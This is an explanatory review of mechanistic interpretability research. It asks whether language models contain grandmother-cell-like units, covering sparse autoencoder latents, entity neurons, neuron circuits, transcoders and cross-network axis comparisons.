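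In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) connect this idea to the older debate about local and distributed codes. When they added a vision transformer's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, the result was close to the activations for a picture of both. Addition alone would not solve the yellow-Volkswagen problem, because a sum doesn't show which colour belongs to which vehicle. Language models can partly avoid this because each token has its own residual stream.

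If activations are sums of a few directions, it might be possible to recover those directions from the activations, which is what sparse autoencoders are designed to do.

### Sparse autoencoders and Claude 3 Sonnet

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its objective is almost the same as the one Olshausen and Field used for photographs, but it computes its activities in one step instead of searching for the best ones. It has many more units than the activations have dimensions. In the version Templeton and colleagues used, the activity of unit i is

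fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

and the reconstruction of the activations x is

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

The vector eᵢ determines what activates the unit, dᵢ is the direction the unit adds to the reconstruction, and aᵢ and b are learned constants. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The two terms again penalise errors and activity. Multiplying each activity by |dᵢ|, the length of its direction, serves the same purpose as Olshausen and Field's rule that kept the strength of the features constant.

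Templeton and colleagues call the autoencoder's units features. Many other researchers call them latents, because the units may not match the features the model itself uses.

Earlier studies had applied the method to small language models, and the 2024 study showed that it also produced understandable results for a large commercial one. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

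One latent responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and in other languages, such as Korean, Russian and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Other latents responded to particular people, including Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart and Rosalind Franklin, or to countries such as Rwanda and Iceland. When the researchers fixed the bridge latent at ten times its maximum activity, the model's answers identified the model itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

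Like concept cells, these latents respond to both names and pictures. The bridge latent was also weakly active for similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, much as concept cells respond weakly to things with related meanings.

However, the latents are units of the autoencoder, and most have no matching neuron in Claude 3 Sonnet. In a random sample of latents from the smallest autoencoder, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. In the model itself, the bridge corresponds at most to a direction across many numbers.

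### Latents in random networks

A direction could still act as a grandmother cell if the model reserved it for one thing and later layers used it to identify that thing. The steering experiment shows that the bridge direction affects what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model normally represents the bridge with this one direction. The autoencoder's training could have produced the one-to-one match between latents and things.

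Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict which words in other examples would activate it. In many settings, particularly with larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each token new random numbers as input every time it appeared.

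The random networks' latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while the trained models' latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network can have a latent for the word "Lincoln", so a good score for a Lincoln latent is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about Lincoln. The bridge latent is much harder to explain this way, because nothing in a random network would link the bridge's English name to its Greek name or to a photograph of it.

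People can also see patterns where none exist. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of sentences that most activated single units of BERT, an older language model. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of these sets, in 82% of the sets that most activated random directions, and in 14% of the sets of random sentences.

Autoencoders do find learned information in cases where researchers can check the answer. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the activations of a network that predicts chess moves, then used the latents to reconstruct the positions of the pieces. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for a network with random weights. But simple classifiers trained to read the board from the same activations scored 0.98, so the autoencoders missed some of this information.

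### Training the autoencoder again

If latents are the model's own units of representation, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find the same ones. The evidence is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with different random starting weights learned substantially different latents. Leask and colleagues (2025) compared two small autoencoders and found that 94% of the latents in one had a similar counterpart in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation. In their experiments, the latents that did not reappear mostly responded to rare surface details of the text and contributed little to the reconstruction. The spaces these latents together spanned did reappear, so the autoencoders may have been describing the same information with different sets of directions.

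The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its latents closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a model's activations well using latents that more training data would largely replace.

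### Why autoencoders favour dedicated latents

The number of latents for a place or person depends on the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in the smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven more specific ones in the largest. If the model had a single direction reserved for San Francisco, the number of San Francisco latents should not depend on the autoencoder's size.

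A larger autoencoder may be finding finer distinctions that the model makes, but splitting can also occur when no finer distinctions exist. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. The sum of error and penalty was lower for a randomly constructed set of 1,000 latents than for the best set of two, unless the penalty was very heavy.

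The penalty can also produce latents that look like grandmother cells. Suppose the model represents Lincoln by adding four features of strength 1 at right angles, for "American", "president", "lawyer" and "nineteenth century". Four latents with directions of length 1, one for each feature, could reconstruct this with a total penalty of 4λ. The sum of the four features has length √4 = 2, so a single Lincoln latent pointing in that direction would need an activation of only 2, for a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the Lincoln latent if he appears often enough in the text. The autoencoder would then have a unit for Lincoln even though the model represents him only as a combination of general features.

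A general latent can fail to activate for something that has its own latent. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with S that did not activate for "short". A latent for "short" activated instead, and its direction also encoded the first letter. Researchers call this feature absorption. Similarly, if a grandmother had her own latent, a latent for old women might respond to every old woman except her.

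Templeton and colleagues found that common things were more likely to have their own latents. The largest autoencoder was more likely than not to have a dedicated latent for a chemical element, city, animal or food if its name appeared more than about once in 12 million tokens, which is roughly one divided by the number of latents in use. It had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. The researchers think the model probably has many more features than they found. But they also point out that it could specify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state", and it could represent some of the boroughs similarly.

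Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them for each direction, but explained 55% of the variance in those directions. Many apparently dedicated latents may therefore be combinations of more general ones, though this result doesn't show whether the model uses the dedicated latents or the general ones.

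### Days of the week on a circle

Some features in language models don't seem to correspond to single directions. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane, with a similar circle for the months. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced only the circular part of a layer's activations with activations from another prompt. For questions about days and months, this had most of the effect of replacing all of the layer's activations.

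An autoencoder that describes activations as sums of single directions can cover such a curve with several latents, each active along one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the responses of individual latents resembled tuning curves. Among the latents for years, some responded to particular decades and others to the last digit. A latent for Monday might therefore be like a visual neuron that responds most strongly to vertical lines, because each has one preferred value on a scale that many units cover together. However, Prieto and colleagues (2026) produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so a circle is not conclusive evidence of a two-dimensional feature.

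### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can test whether autoencoders find the right features by training them on artificial data built from features the researchers chose. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents. Two common types explained about 67% of the variance but found a close match for only three of the directions, while a third type found 99.9% of the directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the types found between 7% and 43% of the features.

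Korznikov's group also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping some of their weights at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of changing one attribute of a thing without affecting others, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal autoencoders. But learned directions worked much better than random ones when Makelov and colleagues tried to control one specific behaviour of GPT-2 by editing a few latents.

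Simpler methods usually work better than latents when researchers already know which concept they want. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts in two Gemma models and found that classifiers trained on labelled examples detected the concepts better than latents did. Prompting a model to write about a concept scored 0.894 out of 2, compared with 0.165 for using latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got considerably better results from latents by choosing them more carefully, though prompting still worked better.

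Latents are more useful for suggesting things to look for. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify people's professions from the activations of a small language model, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read the 67 latents that influenced the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose from 24% to 76% in the group where the classifier had done worst. Switching off 55 random latents made no difference. Switching off selected latents can work even if they are not the model's own units of representation, as long as it removes the misleading information.

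## Single neurons that carry specific content in language models

Several studies from 2026 looked at language models' own MLP neurons rather than autoencoder latents, which are not units of the model itself. Each neuron has input weights that determine which patterns in the residual stream activate it, and output weights that determine what it then adds to the stream.

### A search for entity neurons

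Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that each identify one person, place or other familiar thing. They call them entity cells, by analogy with grandmother cells. They chose 200 popular entities, including 48 people, 82 places and many films. For each entity, they gave the model two prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They also recorded the neurons during 399 general prompts, so that they could express each activation as a number of standard deviations from the neuron's usual level. They then gave each neuron a score:

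stability = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of the activations)

The neuron with the highest score became the candidate for that entity. For example, a neuron with activations of 10 and 12 for the two prompts about Trump has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with activations of 20 and 4 has a higher mean, 12, but its standard deviation is 8, so it scores only 18.

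With just two prompts, a neuron can also score highly by luck. One with activations of 3.00 and 3.02 would score about 906. The score favors consistent activations but doesn't measure selectivity, which a grandmother cell also needs. A neuron with activations of 10 and 12 for every name would score as high as one with those activations for Trump alone.

The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. For 99% of the entities, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six layers. Luck can't explain most of these selections, because the same neurons scored highest when the researchers changed the wording. The neuron for Barack Obama also scored highest for most misspellings and variants of his name, and the neuron for Paris scored highest when the name was written in other scripts. In a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities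 had the same highest-scoring neuron as before.

### Suppressing and activating the neurons

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Yona's group multiplied a neuron's activation by numbers from 1 down to −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. At −3, the score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression impaired recall of the neuron's own entity without disrupting the model generally. The share was lower for people (26 of 48) than for places (56 of 82).

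Multiplying by −3 makes the neuron add the opposite of its usual signal to the residual stream, rather than just silencing it. The fall to 0.123 therefore doesn't show that the model would lose its information about Obama if the neuron were only silenced.

The second test was whether activating an entity's neuron could replace the entity's name in a question. The researchers kept the 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities that the model could already answer. They replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal representation of X to the average for all entities. Then they activated the neuron for the missing entity. They counted an attempt as successful if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

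Activating the entity's own neuron succeeded for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron and 1.8% for the average representation alone. Activating five neurons instead of one increased the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42, out of the 79 in these questions.

This is strong evidence that a single neuron can direct the model to facts about one entity, but the set-up made the task easier in two ways. The average representation already identified X as a familiar entity, so the neuron only had to specify which one. Yona and colleagues also tried nine strengths for each entity and kept the best. These ranged from the neuron's normal activation for that entity to an activation 200 times as far from the average. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the strength this way may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

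The effects were also much weaker in most other models. The comparison below uses a different criterion for activation, based on how far the answer's probability recovered, and allows up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Entities that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
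| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

OLMo's neurons did about as well as Qwen's when activated, but suppressing one of OLMo's also impaired recall of the control entity. Either the other models spread this information over more neurons, or the stability score is worse at finding the right neurons in those models.

### Entities that share a neuron

The paper lists the neuron chosen in Qwen2.5-7B for each of the 200 entities. Three pairs of entities share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. A neuron for Japan could reasonably respond to the Empire of Japan too, but Madrid and Atlético de Madrid are different things, and suppressing their shared neuron impaired recall of both.

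In all three pairs, both names end in the same word, and the researchers measured neuron activity at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond partly to that word. The shared word can't fully explain entity cells, since different neurons respond to Mexico and New Mexico, and the same neuron responds to Paris when it is written in other scripts.

We would expect the other 194 entities to each have their own neuron even if these neurons had no special role. If each entity's neuron were chosen at random from the roughly 114,000 in the first six layers, we would expect only about 0.2 shared pairs. The list also shows only the top neuron for each entity, so we can't tell whether the neuron for Paris responds almost as strongly to France.

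### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers had moved to autoencoders because they thought individual neurons were too polysemantic to explain a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this by comparing circuits, the small parts of a model that are enough to produce a particular behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

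They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. If the kept neurons form a good circuit, the model should still prefer the correct verb, and it should lose that preference when the circuit's activations are replaced instead. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons met both conditions almost perfectly. A circuit built from autoencoder latents needed about the same number of latents.

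Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used an MLP layer's outputs instead of its neurons' activations. Each output is a number added to the residual stream, and it mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Circuits made from the activations were about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

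The researchers then examined how a version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activity of any other group except "state" also changed the answer.

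Some individual neurons match their group's label only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". As in a distributed code, the neurons in a group can together identify Dallas or Austin even if none of them does so alone.

Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 questions about state capitals. Because the neuron plays the same role for many different capitals, it is a local code for a step in the reasoning rather than for any particular city.

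The choice of what to measure also matters for a search in another kind of model. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, studied TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital emergency records and looked for units associated with particular diagnostic codes, such as transport accidents. For each code, they ranked all 2,304 units by how much information their activations carried about it. A unit's surprisal for a code is

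surprisal = −ln(fraction of units that carry at least as much information)

The top unit for any code therefore scores ln 2,304, or 7.74, even if it carries little information. A unit's selectivity is its surprisal for one code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the codes. A unit with surprisals of 6, 1 and 1 for three codes would have a selectivity of 6/8, or 0.75, for the first code.

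The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations. The best combination of surprisal and selectivity was statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some units are moderately selective but none is a grandmother cell. However, they measured the 192 numbers in each layer's output, and Arora's results suggest that it would have been better to measure neurons inside the MLP layers.

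### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Some of the directions found with autoencoder-like methods turn out to be neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Like an MLP neuron, each transcoder latent has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a match if both its directions were close to those of the same neuron.

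They compared 13 transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Matching latents were usually a minority, but they were active so often that they typically accounted for about half of all latent activity in late layers. In the largest Gemma model tested, matching latents made up 37% of the latents in late layers and 83% of the activity.

The latents that matched neurons were also more reproducible. Two transcoders with about 32,000 latents each, trained from different random starting weights, shared about 9,800, of which 7,600 matched neurons. Transcoders with a million latents shared only about 22,000, and roughly half of these matched neurons. Autoencoders trained twice on the same model can learn different latents partly because many of the latents that don't match neurons depend on the starting weights.

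An MLP layer's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a transcoder that copies the layer well would be expected to contain copies of those neurons. Finding them shows that neurons are useful units for describing the layer's computation, but not that each neuron has one meaning. On an automated test of whether a unit responds to one kind of thing, neurons at their strongest activations scored about as well as transcoder latents, but they scored noticeably worse across their whole range of activations. A matching latent was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so it may respond to just one of several things that activate the neuron.

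When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in one layer instead of a neuron reserved for red. Some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. We would expect this from a sparse distributed code.

Neurons were also poor at representing particular two-word phrases. In a test of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder latent for a phrase responded most strongly to that phrase about 76% of the time, while single neurons almost never did. The share for neurons rose to 20% in a Gemma 4 model with a mixture-of-experts design, which divides its MLP neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) likewise found that neurons are much less polysemantic in such models than in ordinary ones. This may be because mixture-of-experts models have more neurons and each one processes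 a narrower range of text, so fewer features have to share a neuron.

The matches between latents and neurons mostly appeared from the middle of the network onwards, but almost all the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B were in the first six layers, so these results aren't direct evidence for those cells. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic.

### Groups of neurons that work together

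In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a program to find groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, whereas the circuit studies began with a task that researchers had chosen. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text and estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction. The program then grouped neurons that were influential on the same texts more often than expected by chance.

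They tested each group on another ten million texts. Removing the group had to change the model's prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. To confirm that keeping the group was what preserved the prediction, they also checked that the prediction changed when they removed the group along with those other neurons.

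One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average. In another test, the researchers kept only these six and four neurons that rank among the most influential for more than a fifth of all texts. Removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers changed the probability by only 0.08.

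Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference. The strongest could produce most of the effect by itself, but two of the others could replace it. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. It resembles the duplicate cells that localists propose, although the six neurons contribute unequally and support a grammatical rule instead of representing a person or thing. Not every group was redundant, since removing a single neuron from a group that copies names from earlier in the text disrupted the prediction.

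The groups explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of the texts, compared with 3% for random groups. Most groups were for common phrases, such as "each other", or for making a particular word less likely. A language model labelled the groups, assigning only 9% to topics such as football and 4% to retrieving information or calculating.

Even so, neurons for people and places may not be rare. Shilov's group examined only the last token of each text, where the model chooses the next word. Yona's group found entity cells at the name itself, which usually comes earlier, so Shilov's method would miss most neurons of that kind. It could also miss a small group of neurons that matters only for an uncommon name, because the program detects only neurons that work together repeatedly.

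### Why causal importance is not enough

A circuit of 200 important neurons out of 459,000 is sparse in the sense that few neurons matter for one task, but this does not show how many other tasks each neuron serves.

Even a selective effect on one entity doesn't prove that a cell is a grandmother cell. If a cell fires for both the grandmother and the great-aunt, silencing it impairs recognition of both equally, but not of the neighbour. An experimenter who used only the neighbour as a control would mistakenly think the cell was a grandmother cell.

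A neuron can also be essential without carrying any specific content. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen model two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they seem to supply a constant signal that the model needs regardless of the answer. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) found a more extreme case, a few "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse.

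In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three small models questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. This made the intermediate answer more likely than the final one for 28 of the 32 questions across the three models. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

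Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, depending on the question and model. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. So finding a small group that controls an answer doesn't show that it is the only group that can. Activations from unrelated questions also greatly weakened the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption rather than a specific signal for Simba.

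Redundancy can also make it hard to tell which neuron is responsible. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a causal test and a ranking by correlation identified the same neuron in only one of five models, possibly because several neurons carried the same information.

Recalling a fact also takes more than identifying the entity. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest sets of layers that had to process a name before a model could complete a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". These sets averaged about five layers in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Qwen3 8B. For about 80% of the facts, they found an alternative set of layers that was also sufficient, though the models may not normally use it.

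These results are compatible with entity cells if an early neuron identifies Merkel and several later layers then retrieve facts about her. Yona and colleagues propose a similar arrangement. A model could then have a local code for some familiar names and still store facts about them in a distributed form.

A more direct test of whether Qwen2.5-7B has such a local code would be to suppress each of the 200 neurons in turn and measure recall for all 200 entities. If the neurons are entity cells, suppressing one should impair recall of its own entity much more than recall of any other. If they belong to a sparse distributed code, suppressing one should often impair recall of several other entities too, most likely related ones, as with Paris and France.

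## Comparing the tuning of single units across brains and networks

The Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B might be an accident of one training run. If separately trained models, or models and brains, develop units with the same preferences, something about the task or how these systems learn must favour those preferences. The usual methods of comparing brains with networks can't show whether this happens, because they don't compare individual units.

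### What distances leave out

Representational similarity analysis is a common method for comparing a person's brain with a network. Researchers show both the same pictures, measure how far apart each system's responses to every pair of pictures are, and correlate the two sets of distances. The systems don't need matching units, or even the same number of units. But rotating a system's axes can change how its units are tuned while preserving every distance, so the result would be the same for units with very different tuning.

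In an example with two units and four pictures, one unit originally responds only to the grandmother and the other only to the postman. A 45° rotation replaces their activations x and y with (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2.

| Picture shows | Original units | Rotated units |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Grandmother | 10, 0 | 7.1, 7.1 |
| Postman | 0, 10 | −7.1, 7.1 |
| Both | 10, 10 | 0, 14.1 |

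The first rotated unit rises for the grandmother and falls for the postman, and the second responds equally to both. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so −7.1 would have to mean a drop below its background rate. The responses to the grandmother and the postman are still 14.1 apart, and all the other distances are unchanged too. A score based on distances therefore can't distinguish a local code from a rotated version in which every unit is mixed.

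Another common method, linear regression, predicts each neuron's response from a weighted sum of all the network's units. It has the same limitation, because the weights can undo the rotation.

A good prediction may also depend on only a small part of what the network represents. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Finn (2026) used language models to predict people's brain activity as they listened to speech. The predictions were just as good when the models' activations were reduced to 1–3% of their original number of dimensions. For a model with 1,000 dimensions, that is 10 to 30 directions, each of which can mix all the units.

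### The rotation test

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; full study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues developed methods that do depend on the axes. For each unit in one system, their matching procedure finds the single unit in the other system with the most strongly correlated responses, then measures the pair's correlation again on new stimuli. The score is the average of these new correlations over all units. The researchers then rotate one system's axes at random and repeat the procedure.

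If two systems both had the original grandmother and postman units, the score would be 1. Rotating one system by 45° would lower the score to 0.71, although the system would still contain the same information. If a system's native axes, the ones given by its individual units, were arbitrary, random rotations would not change the score on average. Axes are called privileged if they match another system better than rotated axes do.

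Khosla and colleagues found privileged axes in sensory areas of the brain and in networks trained on images or sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brain areas and networks that process the same sense. The new scores also separated some models that standard methods had rated about equally similar to the brain.

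In many human studies, however, each axis is a voxel rather than a neuron. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in these small blocks of tissue, each of which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If a voxel responds to faces in everyone, neurons with similar preferences probably lie close together, as they do in the monkey face patches, but none of them has to respond to only one face. fMRI could also miss real grandmother cells, because a voxel would average the responses of neighbouring concept cells with unrelated preferences.

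Voxels also seem to match only partly. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that most of the dimensions shared across people's visual cortices become visible only after researchers rotate each person's activity patterns differently. Only about the ten strongest dimensions had similar locations in different brains. This doesn't contradict Khosla's result, because matching can pair a voxel with one anywhere in the other brain, while the comparison of locations used voxels at the same anatomical position. Better anatomical alignment might also reveal more shared dimensions.

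### Twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families. The models had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, so they were much smaller than today's leading ones. The researchers gave them 627 sentences, recorded the residual stream after each layer, and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence.

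They first compared one model, Pythia-160M, with each of the others and with a copy of itself trained from different starting weights. They then compared all 12 models with fMRI recordings from nine people who had read the same sentences in two experiments. These comparisons used the 273 most reliable voxels among those that responded most selectively to language.

| Comparison | Native axes | Random rotation | Fall |
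|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 0.27 | 0.25 | 8% |
| Brain responses to 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
| Brain responses to 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

The native axes did better for every pair of models and, in both brain experiments, for every model, but the differences are small. At a correlation of 0.27, a unit's best match in another model explains about 7% of its variation, and the correlations with voxels correspond to less than 1%. The 12 results in each row are also not fully independent, because every pair of models includes Pythia-160M and every model was compared with the same few people.

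The copy of Pythia-160M matched the original better than any other model did, with a score of 0.30, but rotation lowered this score by about as much as it lowered the other models' scores. A shared design therefore makes two models more alike without making their native axes noticeably more privileged.

De Varda's group also matched units with linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a made-up word has the right ending, and how pleasant people find a word's meaning. The native axes again did better on average, with an advantage that ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense. At least nine of the 12 models showed the advantage in each set of properties.

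Finally, the researchers searched for the rotation with the highest score. This rotation scored higher than the native axes for every model in every comparison. The margin was large in comparisons with other models and with linguistic properties, and smaller in comparisons with brain responses. The researchers therefore call the native axes "partially canonical."

One rotation shared by all 16 linguistic tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each task. The tasks involve only 23 properties, and the models have hundreds of dimensions, so the models could apparently have had much better axes for all of these properties at once. Training may not have produced such axes because a model also has to represent thousands of other features.

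A privileged axis doesn't have to represent a single concept. If every model had a unit that responded to both French words and digits, the test would find excellent matches for it, even though the unit represented neither. The test measures only whether a unit has a better match than a random mixture of all the units does. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* gives a biological example of an axis without a single preferred feature. Many neurons in visual area V4 respond in a graded way along an axis from the pictures that excite them least to those that excite them most.

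The results also provide little evidence about the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, which are MLP neurons rather than dimensions of the residual stream. Even for MLP neurons, averaging over a whole sentence would dilute a response to one name.

### Why some axes might be privileged

Evolution might have favoured neurons that respond to faces and food because these matter to people. But Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* that artificial networks also develop units selective for particular categories, even though nothing is biologically important to a network.

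They propose instead that the cause is the nonlinear function each unit applies to its own input. A rectifier, for example, has no effect on the original grandmother and postman units because their activations are never negative. In the rotated version, it changes the response to the postman from (−7.1, 7.1) to (0, 7.1), which reduces the distance between the responses to the postman and the grandmother from 14.1 to 7.1. Although rotation alone preserves distances, the choice of axes therefore affects what the next layer receives.

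Srivastava and colleagues trained 180 networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. They also rewarded some networks for matching a reference network's axes and others for not matching them. The networks trained to match were significantly more accurate than those trained not to, whichever layer was used for the matching, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. However, the matching score reflects the whole population's activity as well as individual units, so training a network to lower it could also have pushed the network away from useful features, regardless of which axes those features lay along.

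*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes a way to test, without a reference network, whether a network's activations cluster around particular directions, such as its built-in axes. The results suggest that they tend to do so.

### Why hard tasks might produce matching units

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that under certain conditions two networks must have matching units. It calls two layers weakly aligned if weighted sums of one layer's activity, plus constants, can reproduce the other's. It calls them strongly aligned if each unit in one layer has a partner in the other with the same activity, apart from a change of scale.

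The argument depends on the kink in a rectifier's output, which stays at zero until the input becomes positive and then rises. The kink is at x = 0 for the original grandmother unit and at x = y for the first rotated unit. No weighted sum can move or remove a kink. So if weighted sums can convert one network's activity into the other's both before and after the rectifiers, the two networks' kinks must be in the same places, and their units must match.

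This applies only to units the task actually uses, meaning that their inputs cross zero for some stimuli and their outputs affect the next layer. The theorem gives a minimum for the fraction of units that match:

matched fraction ≥ units the task requires / units in the layer

If a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can solve the task with fewer than 80, at least 80% of the units must match. For an easier task that requires only 20 units, the guaranteed match falls to 20%. A second theorem extends the result to earlier layers. If two networks solve a hard enough task with the minimum number of units, and their final layers are weakly aligned, their earlier layers must be aligned too.

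The simplest versions assume perfect weak alignment, which real networks don't have, but Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions that allow small errors. It is less clear whether real networks and brains are close to using the minimum number of units. The duplicate cells that localists propose, for example, would raise the number above that minimum.

One large comparison gives little support to the theory that hard tasks force networks towards the same solution. If they did, we might expect the best-performing models to share the most. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, looked for shared dimensions in how 162 vision models represent the similarity of objects. Differences in the models' performance, size, design, objective and training data did not explain why some dimensions appeared in many models. But these dimensions came from similarities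 between objects, not from individual units, and performance is only a rough guide to how tightly a task constrained a model.

### Readout and the optimiser

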